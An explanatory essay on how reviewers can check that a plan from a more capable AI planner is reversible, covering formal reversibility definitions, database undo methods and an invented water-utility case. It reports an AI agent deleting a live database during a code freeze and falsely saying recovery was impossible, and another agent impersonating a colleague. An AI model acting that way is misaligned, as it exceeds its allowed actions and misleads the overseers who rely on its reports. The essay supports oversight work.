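# Checking that a real-world plan can be reversed when its consequences cannot be foreseen

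## What reversibility means and why a reviewer cannot simply look ahead

A plan is reversible if the people who approved it can later return to a state of affairs they accept, without spending or losing more than they accept. Several fields have worked on versions of this idea. Designers of nuclear waste repositories ask whether a later generation could dig the waste up. International lawyers ask whether a government that has seized a factory can hand it back, or can only pay for it. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of computer science in which programs search for sequences of actions that reach a goal, ask whether some further sequence would undo the effects of a given action.

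Reversibility matters more when the plan comes from an AI system that understands its consequences better than everyone who has to approve it. Those people cannot reliably judge the plan on its merits. They might still hope to establish at least that a bad result would not be permanent, but that depends on what the result is, which they cannot predict.

### Who proposes, who judges, who acts

Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, describes what he calls an open agency, an arrangement for large jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug. Generative models produce many different plans on request. Separate models criticise and compare the plans, and people use these critiques and comparisons to choose one. Other agents then carry out the chosen plan in steps, under budgets and schedules, while monitoring systems follow the results and guide revisions. Drexler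 contrasts this with a single agent that plans and acts on its own, and whose plans may stay hidden inside it.

Here, the planner is the system that proposes a plan, and it is more capable than the people who judge it. The reviewer is the person or body that approves or refuses the plan before and during execution.

Splitting the roles does not by itself give the reviewer the planner's foresight. Drexler says that the architecture describes roles and relationships, and that arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of them. A critic as capable as the planner might catch what the reviewer would miss, but the reviewer would then have to decide whether to trust the critic, which is much the same problem. The split does give the reviewer a written plan to inspect and a series of increments to interrupt.

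### An invented example: the water utility

The following case is made up. A city water utility loses a great deal of water through cracked mains and asks a planner to halve the leakage. The planner proposes four steps:

- (A) Install new software to control the valves.
- (B) Sign a ten-year contract for the supply of a sealing resin.
- (C) Dose the mains with the resin, which travels with the water and hardens inside cracks.
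- (D) Publish the full map of the network, so that repair firms can bid for the leaks that remain.

The utility's board is the reviewer. It can read every step of the plan, but nobody on the board can say how the resin will behave after eight years in old iron pipe, who will download the map, or what the software will do in a heatwave while half the mains carry fresh resin. The planner may well have answers, but the board has no independent way to check them.

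### The definition, part by part

Call the set of all states the plan could lead to its outcome set, *O*, and call the state the reviewer wants to be able to get back to the accepted state, *s*\*. A recovery path is a sequence of actions that leads from an outcome back to the accepted state. The plan is reversible when the following holds:

*For every outcome o in O there is a recovery path r, open to the reviewer's side, with cost(r) ≤ k and time(r) ≤ T, that ends within a tolerance ε of s\*.*

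The reviewer has to specify how much money and time a reversal may take, and which end states count as reversed. The board might allow 5 million euros and thirty days, and might accept any end state in which the water meets the legal standard at every tap, the pressure is within 5 percent of today's, and no stranger holds a map of the pumping stations. Without such limits "reversible" means very little, because almost anything except death can be reversed with unlimited money and enough time.

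*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) is the closest formal match in the literature. It examines whether an action with several possible outcomes can be reversed from each of them within a budget *k*. An action is weakly reversible within *k* if, from every outcome, at least one run of the recovery procedure succeeds at a cost of *k* or less. It is strongly reversible within *k* if the recovery procedure is certain to succeed and every run costs *k* or less.

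In their example, each action a shopping agent takes costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. Suppose the agent has placed an order and wants to get back to the point where the item was in the cart. If the shop has not shipped the item, the agent cancels the order, searches again and adds the item to the cart, for a total of 3. If the item has shipped, the agent must return it before searching and adding it again, for a total of 12. A budget below 12 is therefore not enough to guarantee that the order can be reversed, even if every step goes well. The item can also sell out before the agent gets it back into the cart, which forces the agent to search again, and there is no limit on how often this can happen. If we assume that an action repeated forever eventually produces each of its possible results, the agent is certain to get the item back into the cart, but the worst-case cost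 has no upper limit. By contrast, adding an item to the cart can be undone with one action at cost 1, whatever the outcome. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent could take actions like this without human review, but should refer to a human any action that lacks an acceptable strong bound.

A reviewer who is told that "a way back exists" should therefore ask how strong that claim is. A way back that works only with luck gives little reassurance to a board responsible for drinking water.

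"For every outcome there is a path" allows a different path for each outcome, so it is a weaker requirement than "there is a path that works for every outcome." *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) studies a requirement closely related to the stronger one, in which an action is uniformly reversible if one fixed sequence undoes it no matter which state the agent was in when it acted. If each outcome has its own remedy, somebody has to find out which outcome has occurred. Canonaco and colleagues assume that the agent can always see this. The utility cannot, because for some months resin that has hardened inside a valve may look the same from the control room as resin that has hardened inside a crack. A single remedy for every case, such as closing off a district and supplying it by tanker, avoids the diagnosis but usually costs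 more.

"Open to the reviewer's side" excludes paths that only someone else can take. If only the planner understands the new valve settings, or if the old software runs only on controllers scrapped in step A, the board has no recovery path, even if the documents describe one. Willingness also matters. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011), a brochure on burying radioactive waste deep underground, notes that programmes that provide for retrieval assume a future society able and willing to carry it out.

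According to the brochure, going back need not be easy, but the effort should be reasonable. Flexibility decreases as the project advances, and the agency wants programmes to tell the public this. Late retrieval would expose workers to radiation, might require new buildings, and would need the same level of authorisation as the original burial. A recovery plan therefore has consequences of its own, and somebody has to review it too.

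A time limit on reversal can also defeat its purpose. Bergen, who examines whether geological disposal counts as a reversible technology, relays Barthe's criticism that the ability to retrieve the waste fades over roughly a century. It may take far longer than that to discover that a repository is performing worse than expected, or to develop a technology that makes the waste harmless. The resin could have the same defect on a smaller scale. If the utility can flush it out only during the first two days and its faults appear in the fifth year, the utility will find them too late to flush it out.

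The definition has two limits. First, the budget in Canonaco and colleagues' framework covers the recovery actions but not the damage people suffer before the recovery is complete. Three weeks of contaminated water followed by a full return to clean water would satisfy the formula, unless the board includes its customers' health in the accepted state. This is one reason to agree with the Nuclear Energy Agency that being able to retrieve waste does not justify going ahead with a repository nobody has shown to be safe. Second, the definition depends on a tolerance. No return is exact in every respect, if only because time has passed, so someone must declare which respects matter. Anything left out of that declaration can change permanently while the plan still counts as reversible.

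### Why the first "every" seems to need foresight

Most of the definition concerns things a reviewer can investigate today, such as money, spare parts, and who holds the keys. The opening words are harder to check, because to confirm that a path exists from every outcome, the reviewer apparently has to know what the outcomes are.

The board needs an outcome set that contains whatever actually happens. A forecast does not provide this, because it picks out only the state that the plan is expected to produce. Checking that the board could recover from that state shows only that it can recover when everything goes as expected, and it will mostly want to go back when things have gone some other way. The board does not need to know how likely each outcome is, and the models that Canonaco and colleagues use contain no probabilities. This makes the task easier than prediction in one respect, but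 the board must also consider remote possibilities that a forecaster could ignore.

It is also worse for the set to be too small than too large. If it is too large, the board will needlessly refuse some reversible plans, but if it is too small, the board will certify a plan that cannot be reversed from the outcome that occurs, and it will have no sign of the mistake when it approves the plan. The board cannot avoid this by including everything that is physically possible, because then no plan would pass, not even a decision to leave the mains alone.

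In the shopping example, the outcome set comes from an action model, a written description of when the agent can take each action and what the action changes. The shop's software keeps that description short, since an order has either shipped or it hasn't. Nobody has a comparable list for resin in an old pipe network. The board could ask the planner for one and examine each entry, but it would have much more trouble noticing a missing entry.

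So the reviewer has to rely on proxies, which are properties that someone can check now and take as signs of reversibility, such as a backup or a cancellation clause. How useful a proxy is depends on how the missing forecast is handled and what sort of reversal the reviewer has in mind.

### Stopping, restoring, improving, compensating

People use "reversal" for at least four different things, and a plan may offer one without the others.

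Stopping a plan is the weakest form of reversal. At the utility, turning off the dosing pumps does not remove the resin. Bergen counts a technology as reversible only if it is possible both to stop its further development and to undo its undesirable outcomes. The International Law Commission (1993), the United Nations body that drafts rules on the responsibility of states, likewise treats ceasing a wrongful act and restoring what it disturbed as separate remedies. In an extreme case from *Abortable plans* (Yudkowsky, 2016), switching off an AI would not stop the self-replicating machines it had already built.

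Even stopping can be hard. Bergen draws on the theory of path dependence, in which many small commitments, each hard to undo, reinforce one another until changing course becomes unrealistic. These commitments can be physical, but they can also be regulations or habits of risk assessment. Step B, a contract for ten years of purchases, is one such commitment. It changes nothing in the pipes, but it makes step C expensive to abandon.

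Exact restoration means a return to the earlier state in every respect that the reviewer declared to matter. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies the actions of AI agents that use software tools. It calls an action "reversible" only if it has an exact inverse, such as creating a file, which can be undone by deleting it. An action is "compensable" if a further action can make the result acceptable without cancelling it. Deleting the only copy of some data is "irreversible". The paper also distinguishes the agent's working context, which its operators can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which can be only partly rolled back. The two are easy to confuse, but removing the record of a sent email from the agent's context does not unsend the email.

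A return to a state at least as good as the old one falls between restoration and compensation. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011), a study of planning problems, defines a formal counterpart, in which an action is "at least invertible" if another action brings back every fact that held before, possibly along with some new ones. This definition matches "at least as good" only if the new facts are harmless, and resin in the mains would be a harmful one. A more natural case for the utility would be to dig up a main that the resin has ruined and lay new pipe, which leaves the street better off than before, at considerable expense.

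Compensation offsets an effect without removing it. The International Law Commission ranks it behind restoration and cites a case about a factory at Chorzów, in which the court held that the state had to restore the business or, if that was impossible, pay its value. The Commission's draft also releases a state from restoration when the burden would be out of all proportion to what the injured state would gain from restoration instead of compensation. Compensation is often the best available remedy, but someone has to judge whether the offset is enough, and that person may not be the one who suffered the loss. For example, Zhai and colleagues count a correction sent after a mistaken email as compensation, but the user decides whether the result is acceptable, without any say from the recipients.

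The four steps of the utility's plan come apart quite clearly along these lines.

| Step | Stopping | Exact restoration | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: valve software | Go over to manual control | Reinstall the old version and settings, if the utility kept them | Repair pipes that burst under wrong pressures |
| B: resin contract | Place no more orders | Annul the contract, if the supplier agrees | Pay a termination fee |
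| C: resin in the mains | Turn off the dosing pumps | Flush the pipes before the resin hardens; afterwards, no known way | Supply bottled water, pay damages |
| D: network map | Take the page down | Only if nobody has copied the map | Put guards on the exposed sites |

A reviewer who asks only whether each step is "reversible" could get an honest yes for all four steps. Even specialists use the word loosely. The Nuclear Energy Agency uses "reversal" to mean going back on a decision, which may only mean changing direction from then on.

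### Back to which state?

The accepted state still needs a definition. It could be the state on the day before the plan began, or the state the world would have reached by now without the plan. These differ when other things change in the meantime, as they do in a city.

Lawyers have long faced this choice. The International Law Commission records both definitions of restitution and adopts the return to the earlier state, because it "can be clearly determined" without a theoretical reconstruction of what might have been. Compensation then covers losses in the meantime. The same reasoning applies well to a reviewer who lacks foresight. The utility can measure its pressure and water quality the day before step A, but a reviewer would have to forecast the network that would have existed two years later without the plan.

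Using the earlier state as the reference point can also cause problems, as work on discouraging AI agents from causing side effects shows. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalized simulated agents for deviating from a baseline state. Their score, relative reachability, measures how far an action puts other states out of reach. In one of their small grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with the starting state as its baseline takes the dish off the belt. In another world, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. If the baseline is instead the world in which the agent did nothing, the vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back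 on the belt.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduces a test environment for side effects, notes that a starting-state baseline takes no computation but counts all natural change as a side effect, while a do-nothing baseline requires a full simulation and does not work in chaotic environments. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that once an agent has done something with large effects, a do-nothing baseline leads the agent to reverse as much as possible, regardless of the harm this may do.

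Both faults can arise at the utility. Suppose that two years into the plan the board wants out. Since then the city has built a new district and connected it to the mains, and the resin has prevented a large pipe from bursting. A strict return to the starting state would mean disconnecting the new district, and a strict return to the world without the plan would mean a burst pipe. The board wants neither. Its best rule is probably to take the starting measurements as the reference, adjust them for outside changes it can document, and accept anything at least as good. People can still argue about whether a fall in pressure came from the software or from a dry summer, but the board can collect evidence because these events have already happened.

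### Four substitutes for a forecast

A reviewer who cannot predict the outcome has four other ways to partly verify the first "every". Each replaces the forecast with an assumption that is easier to check, though each assumption has drawbacks.

One option is to cover all outcomes instead of predicting one. The board could confine the resin to a single district with its own reservoir, behind closed valves. The resin's effects would then stay in that district, and a recovery path that works for the district's worst state would work for all its other states. Similarly, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency, buried waste is easier to retrieve because the repository keeps it contained in a limited volume. The reviewer now depends on the valves. If they leak, or if the plan also has effects that do not travel through pipes, more outcomes were possible than the board thought.

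The reviewer can also delay the effects. The board might approve the map but keep it off the website for sixty days, or sign a contract that lets either side withdraw within a set period. Until the plan has effects outside the organization, cancelling it restores the earlier situation almost exactly, and nobody has to know what it would have led to. But a delay only postpones the problem unless somebody learns something in the meantime.

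The board can measure the effects as they appear instead of predicting them. It doses the water on a few streets, samples it every day, and decides whether to continue. The Nuclear Energy Agency recommends similar hold points, at which the responsible body considers whether to reverse earlier decisions, using criteria that everyone agreed on beforehand. This works for effects that appear while recovery is still possible, but six months of clean samples provide little evidence about a resin that breaks down in year eight.

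Finally, the reviewer can keep ready what would be needed to reverse the plan. The utility stores the old controllers, pays a tanker company to stay on call, sets money aside, and makes sure some staff can still run the valves by hand. Preparations like these help in many outcomes that nobody listed, but they become less reliable over time as staff retire and the tanker company finds other customers. A step of the plan may also use up something the reversal needs, as step A would if the installers took the old controllers away.

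## Undo mechanisms: snapshots, inverse actions and compensation

The most developed methods of preparing to reverse an action come from computing. Programs crash halfway and people type in wrong figures, so database engineers have spent decades building ways to undo changes. They can save the old state and restore it, carry out the opposite of each step, or take a further action to compensate for the effect. All three methods reduce how much the reviewer has to predict, but some reduce it much more than others.

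### Saving the earlier state

A snapshot is a full copy of something, such as a file or a database, as it stood at one moment. Someone has to make it before the risky action. If the action goes badly, an operator can restore the snapshot, which overwrites the current version.

An operator can restore a snapshot without knowing what went wrong. Suppose the utility's new valve software scrambles its settings in a way nobody has seen before. The previous day's copy is unaffected, and restoring it takes the same few commands as it would after a typing error. The same procedure works whatever the software did, as long as the damage is limited to what the operator copied, so a snapshot gives a reviewer more assurance without a forecast than any other undo mechanism.

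Copying a whole database before every change would be slow, so databases also keep a log. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes this method for transactions, which are groups of changes that must all take effect or leave no trace, such as withdrawing money from one account and depositing it in another. For each change, the program logs how to undo and redo it. If the transaction fails partway, the database works back through the undo records to reverse every change the transaction made. If a disk fails, the database can load an old snapshot and apply the redo records to bring it up to date.

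Gray compares the log to the thread that Ariadne gave Theseus. Theseus followed it back out of the labyrinth, but retracing his path did not undo his killing of the Minotaur. Hansel and Gretel's trail of crumbs was also a log, and they lost it when a bird ate the crumbs, so Gray concludes that the records should be kept on several devices that fail independently. A reviewer should also require that the planner cannot delete them.

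This automatic undo ends when the transaction commits. After that, according to Gray, only another transaction can alter its effects. Most transactions commit within seconds, but the utility's board may not regret the plan until years later. By then it would need old snapshots or a database that never overwrites anything. Gray describes proposals for such databases, which store each new value with a timestamp alongside the old ones, much as accountants add a correcting entry instead of altering the books. An operator can then look up the state on any past date, as long as somebody keeps the records. Gray leaves open how this should work for real devices, such as nuclear reactor rods, where writing a new value moves a physical object.

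### Running the steps backwards

Some actions have an exact inverse, so the operator can undo them using only a list of what was done, without copying anything beforehand. To undo a plan made up of such actions, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, the operator runs their inverses in reverse order, from *a*ₙ⁻¹ to *a*₁⁻¹.

The order in which actions are undone matters whenever two of them change the same thing. Suppose the software opens a valve from 40 to 60 percent, and an hour later from 60 to 75. Working backwards, the operator returns the valve to 60 and then to 40. If the operator undid the actions in their original order, the valve would go to 40 and then to 60, and end up 20 points further open than it started.

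Inverse actions can work better than a snapshot when someone else has changed the data since the snapshot was taken. Suppose the utility's stock list shows 100 pipe couplings. The software adds 20 by mistake, making 120, and a storekeeper then books out 30, leaving 90. Restoring the saved figure gives 100 and erases the storekeeper's entry, while subtracting 20 gives the correct figure of 70. Subtraction works because additions and subtractions commute, meaning that their order does not affect the result. Restoring the snapshot fails because overwriting a figure does not commute with other changes to it. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, treat commutation as a key notion in removing one transaction while leaving later ones in place.

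To use an inverse action, the operator has to know what the original action really did. Suppose a valve is 90 percent open when the operator tries to open it by 20 points. It stops at 100, so the inverse action, closing it by 20 points, leaves it at 80. A snapshot would have recorded the original 90 percent. A reviewer who relies on inverses therefore relies on the description of each action, including how it behaves in unusual conditions, which are when the board is most likely to want the plan undone.

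### Sagas, and remedies that can fail

A transaction that runs for days can keep other users waiting for the same data. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of short transactions, which they called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect as soon as it finishes, and other users' transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions run to amend any completed part.

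A travel agency's software might reserve a flight, reserve a hotel and then charge the customer's card. If the charge fails, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. It keeps a list of the completed steps and a prepared remedy for each one, and runs the remedies when a step fails. It does not save an earlier state of the airline's records, which it could not restore anyway.

Korth and colleagues say that compensation guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the one the database would have reached without the original transaction. In their example, a customer returns goods to a shop that, because of the sale, may already have ordered new stock from its supplier and added the customer to a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether it cancels that order, keeps the address, and offers a refund or only store credit. So somebody has to decide in advance what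 counts as compensating for each step, and a reviewer who approves a saga also approves those decisions.

Korth and colleagues judge whether a compensation is correct by comparing what happened with a hypothetical run in which the other transactions took place but the cancelled one did not. This is the do-nothing baseline again, but a database designer, unlike the utility, can work it out by tracing how each transaction's program would run on different data.

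Korth and colleagues also require that a compensation, once begun, must complete, since it would make no sense to abort it. Software can often meet this requirement by retrying until the compensation succeeds, but retrying cannot cancel a delivery that has reached the customer. AxonOps, a vendor of database tools, warns in its documentation that cancelling a shipment may fail if the goods have already left. It advises designers to put steps that have no compensation last, because no later failure can then require the software to undo them.

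This is good advice, but it helps the water utility only a little. Neither hardened resin nor a published map can be fully remedied, and only one of them can come last. If the board doses the mains and then finds that it cannot publish the map, it has already taken a step it cannot take back. The ordering also helps only when a plan stops partway. The board is more worried about completing the plan and finding five years later that it was a mistake, when it may need to reverse any of the steps, including the last.

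A failed remedy can also leave the utility in neither the old situation nor the new one, for example if it has cancelled the resin contract but cannot reinstall the old valve software. Each remedy therefore needs its own fallback, or at least someone with the authority to decide what happens next.

### The recovery boundary

Every undo mechanism has a recovery boundary, which encloses the things it can restore. The state of the world before the plan is (*x*, *y*), where *x* is everything inside the boundary and *y* is everything outside. The plan changes this to (*x*′, *y*′). A perfect restore then produces (*x*, *y*′), because it returns *x*′ to *x* but does not change *y*′.

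The plan counts as reversible only if *y*′ is acceptable in every outcome or can be repaired some other way. The undo mechanism leaves only the part of the world outside the boundary to forecast. The restored state *x* must also be compatible with *y*′, the changed state outside. The combination (*x*, *y*′) may never have existed before, and it can be worse than not undoing anything. If a shop restores last night's copy of its accounts after sending out the morning's orders, its records will show those orders as unsent, and the staff may send them all again.

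Gray classed operations on real devices, such as cash dispensers and airplane wings, as "real" actions that nobody can undo. In an interview twenty-five years later, The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), he explained that a magnetic spot on a disk can always change back, and that changes are reversible as long as they stay inside the system. Once they have effects outside it, as when a machine drills a hole in metal, any compensation has to come from outside the computer's world.

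If a program sends a message and then rolls back to a point before sending it, the program has no record of the message, but the recipient still has it. So before releasing any output, the program has to make sure that it will never need to return to a point before that output. Engineers call this the output commit problem, and they usually solve it by holding the output until this is certain, which is a form of escrow. AI agents have the same problem. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that restoring an agent's saved memory does not undo what the agent has already done to outside services.

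Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, break exact restoration into three requirements:

- Somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history that is still accessible or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever is to carry out the restoration can already write that state back, without needing another person to step in.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

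A log of what happened may provide the record without giving anyone the power to restore the earlier state. The board can check the record and the access rights before approval by looking at the backups and trying the passwords. It cannot check the requirement about outsiders in advance, because that concerns events after approval, so it has to keep outsiders away from the change or find out later whether they have seen it.

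However widely engineers draw the boundary, some effects always stay outside it:

- Disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi treat the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete the stored message, because no backup can make the readers forget it.
- Other people's decisions. The shop's supplier may have bought materials or turned away another customer because of an order that the shop then cancels.
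- Consumed material. The utility can buy more resin, but that is compensation, and the money is gone as well.
- Elapsed time. Recovering a hospital's lost records does not give its doctors back the hours they worked without them.

Some of these effects, such as a plan's electricity use, are too small to matter. Disclosure is harder to dismiss, because its importance depends on what the reader later does with the information.

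### What happened when people tested undo

Waghmare and Sufi also ran a series of small recovery experiments, in support of a scheme that rates AI agents' tools by how reversible their actions are. In one of them, an agent edited a text file and a recovery procedure then tried to remove the edit. They used four versions of the file, with two kinds of characters and two kinds of line ending, and put each through four situations. They tried three procedures every time, which gives 48 observations. One procedure restored the whole file from a copy. Another restored it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the original, the agent's version and the current version, and tried to take out the agent's edit alone. All four versions of the file gave the same results:

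| Situation | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original text returns | Original text returns | Original text returns |
| Later edit to a different paragraph | Later work lost | No restore, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Later edit to the same line | Later work lost | No restore, later work kept | No restore, later work kept |
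| No copy available beforehand | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld |

Restoring the whole file erased later work in all eight cases where there was any. The more careful procedures kept that work, but when the edits overlapped, they left the agent's mistake in place for a person to sort out. With either approach, an old snapshot becomes less useful the longer people keep working after the plan starts.

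The experiments with Git, a program that software teams use to keep successive versions of their code, revealed a different problem. Git's documentation gives a command for undoing a commit, which is a newly recorded version. In ordinary cases the command worked. But when the agent committed in the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work, the command restored the files and lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. In another test, a contributor made a commit after the agent's. Because the command undoes the latest commit, it removed the contributor's commit from the current line of work and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file was still on disk.

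Waghmare and Sufi found smaller leftovers in SQLite, a database program. If an agent creates a table that numbers its rows automatically, deleting that table leaves an empty internal table behind. This is probably harmless, but it means that the restoration is not exact. In a more worrying test, someone added a row to the agent's new table before the undo. Deleting the table destroyed the row, and the database then matched its original state exactly. A reviewer who compared the two states would have concluded that the recovery had succeeded. Waghmare and Sufi therefore want recovery tests to check separately that legitimate later work has survived.

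They also tested whether a half-written text survives when an agent closes the browser tab and the tab is reopened. An unsaved draft in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. An unsaved draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. When the page saved a copy locally after every keystroke, the draft survived in all three browsers. Restarting the browser under a different user profile, which they tried only in Chromium and Firefox, lost even these saved drafts. The results show that an action's name, such as "close tab", is not enough to tell whether the action can be reversed. They do not show that one browser is better than another, because the browsers were set up differently.

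These cases were all artificial. Waghmare and Sufi chose them because they suspected a weakness or wanted to check a specific claim, so the cases don't show how often undo fails in practice. They do refute the general claim that an action is reversible because an undo command exists. A better question is whether anybody has run the command under the conditions in which the board would need it, with other people's work already built on top of the change.

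### Is anything under the system's control irreversible?

Fokou (2026) makes a much stronger claim about the design for AI agents proposed in *PARALLAX*: "No action within the system's domain of control is truly irreversible." The design splits an agent into separate programs. One contains the language model and can only suggest actions, and another checks the suggestions and carries them out. Before a destructive action, a component called Chronicle takes a snapshot of whatever the action will change, and the user can later order a rollback.

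If "domain of control" means the things that the system can restore, this claim is true by definition and gives a reviewer no information. If it means everything on the user's machine that the system can change, Fokou's own account of the working program contradicts the claim in several places.

By default, Chronicle keeps 100 snapshots, for 30 days. An agent that overwrites a hundred unimportant files after an important one could displace the important file's snapshot, whether by accident or on purpose. A mistake discovered in the sixth week would be permanent. Fokou's general principle lists database writes among the actions that need a snapshot, but the description of the program mentions only overwriting files, deleting files and changing configurations. The program also does not examine a script's contents before running it, so it is hard to see how Chronicle could identify the files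 the script would delete. Even when Chronicle has the right copy, restoring it may destroy edits somebody else has made since, as in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

Fokou's evaluation consists of 280 simulated attacks, of which the default setup blocked 98.9 percent. That is evidence about preventing bad actions, and Fokou reports no test of how well rollback works after an attack succeeds. Fokou fairly limits the claim by noting that sent emails, published messages and calls to other companies' services may not be reversible and should need human approval. A defensible version of the claim would be that the user can restore a file for up to 30 days, provided that Chronicle copied it, there are fewer than a hundred newer snapshots, and nobody minds losing later changes. This narrower claim is still useful, and a reviewer can check it without predicting what the agent will do to the file.

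### Deciding to undo

Undo mechanisms have to be triggered by someone or something. A database automatically rolls back a transaction that fails. A plan that goes wrong more slowly needs a person who notices the problem, believes that recovery is possible, and has not made matters worse in the meantime.

In July 2025 an AI agent from Replit, a company whose customers build software by instructing such agents, deleted a production (live) database. The customer, Jason Lemkin, had ordered a code freeze, so the agent should not have changed anything. A rollback later worked, although the agent had reportedly told Lemkin that it would not (Fortune, 2025). According to Lemkin's own account in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI systems, he was told that recovery was impossible and that all earlier versions of the database were gone.

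The reports differ a little on how Lemkin got the data back. Fortune writes that he recovered it "manually", while Vanlightly, a software engineer who discussed the case on his blog, writes that Lemkin went against the agent's advice and performed the rollback. Both report that the agent had wrongly said the data could not be recovered. Lemkin suspected that the agent either had made up its answer or did not know about the recovery options.

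The agent's mistake was pessimistic, and a customer who believed it might have started again from nothing and perhaps overwritten the surviving copies. An optimistic mistake would have been worse at the approval stage, when the customer was deciding how much to let the agent touch. A planner's claim that a plan can be undone is not good evidence, and neither is its claim that nothing more can be done. A planner more capable than Replit's agent would presumably know more about backups, but the board could still check its answer only by trying a restore.

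After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better rollback, a mode in which the agent only plans, and automatic separation of the development database from the live one. The separation may well be the most valuable of these changes, because it keeps the agent's mistakes in the part of the system where they are easy to undo.

A larger set of failures suggests that usually nobody attempts a rollback. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that restoring the agents' own state to the moment before the error would have been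 enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in a plan or policy, so the restored agents would have repeated the mistake.

One of their examples also shows the boundary problem. An agent in a simulated software company needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, a question. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back, because the name was stored in a system the agent shared with others.

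These figures need some caution because a language model did the classifying, and because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, which leaves out any run in which an agent noticed a mistake and recovered fully. Still, the 56 runs suggest a limit that better backups would not remove. If the utility restores its old valve settings and then asks the same planner the same question, it should expect much the same plan.

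### Undoing the valve software and the map

Before approving step A, the new valve software, the board can have its engineers copy the old software and all its settings, store the copies where the planner cannot reach them, and keep the old controllers if the copies run on nothing else. It can then have the utility's own staff install the new software in one district and go back to the old version. None of this requires anyone to predict how the new software will behave in a heatwave.

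The boundary includes only the controllers. It excludes burst pipes, flooded cellars, and a factory's decision to buy its own pump because the pressure has become unreliable. The board needs money and repair crews to deal with these.

The old settings may also no longer suit the network. The utility probably chose its pumping pressures to make up for water lost through cracks. Once the resin in step C has sealed many of those cracks, the same settings could raise the pressure in old pipes and burst them. A restore that worked in a trial before step C might therefore do damage after it, so the board should have its engineers repeat the trial on a small area once the resin is in place. They should also consider the speed of the restore, because a computer can run a log of valve movements backwards in seconds, but closing large valves that fast sends a pressure surge through the pipes.

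By then the staff will have changed some settings by hand, for instance to serve a newly built district. Restoring the whole configuration would erase these changes, just as restoring a whole file erased later edits in the experiments. The utility could instead log whether the staff or the new software made each change and reverse only the software's, leaving an engineer to decide where the two sets of changes overlap.

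After step D, publishing the map, an employee can restore the old website exactly, in a minute, from a copy the utility keeps. This will make almost no difference to the risk the board wanted to guard against, since anyone who downloaded the map still has it.

The server's access log allows a limited check afterwards. If the log is complete and shows that nobody opened the file before the employee took it down, the board can reasonably treat the publication as undone. If it shows forty downloads, the board knows roughly how large the problem is, but not who received copies from those forty. When the board approves the plan, it cannot rely on nobody downloading the map, because the map is published for repair firms to download. Once they have, only compensation is left, and the utility will have to keep paying for guards as long as the map remains accurate.

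## Proving that a way back exists from a description of the actions

Testing a restore shows only that it works under the conditions of the test. The utility's network has hundreds of valves and pumps, and their settings can combine in far more ways than anyone could test. But if the engineers write down what each action requires and what it changes, a program can sometimes prove that a way back exists from every combination. Nobody has to predict which combination will occur, though the proof depends on the description being correct.

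### Describing an action

The simplest standard notation for an action model is STRIPS, which dates from 1971. A STRIPS model starts with a list of facts, each either true or false, and a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Every action has three lists:

- preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take the action
- added facts, which the action makes true
- deleted facts, which the action makes false

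The state after the action is then:

*new state = (old state ∪ added facts) ∖ deleted facts*

For example, the action "close valve 7" might have the preconditions "valve 7 is open" and "valve 7 has power". It adds "valve 7 is closed" and deletes "valve 7 is open". The valve still has power afterwards because the action neither adds nor deletes that fact, and everything else in the city stays as it was for the same reason.

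### Undoable in every state

*Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) calls an action undoable in a state if, after the action is taken there, some sequence of actions leads back to exactly that state. An action is simply undoable if this holds in every state that the system can reach from its starting point and in which the action is possible. It is universally undoable if this holds in every state that satisfies its preconditions, including states the system can never reach.

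Universal undoability addresses the reviewer's main difficulty, which is that the board cannot predict the state of the network when the new software closes valve 7. The board doesn't need to predict it, because the proof covers every state in which the software could close the valve. The proof also remains valid if the plan changes, since it depends only on the actions and not on the starting point or the goal.

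In ZenoTravel, a standard test problem for planning programs, an aeroplane uses one level of fuel per flight. Suppose a plane flies from Lyon to Turin and its fuel drops from level 3 to level 2. To undo this, the plane refuels to level 3 in Turin, flies back to Lyon, which lowers its fuel to level 2, and refuels to level 3 there. Without refuelling, it would arrive in Lyon with its fuel at level 1. The refuelling plan restores every fact in the model to its old value. The same steps work for any two cities, wherever the other planes are, so the flight is universally undoable.

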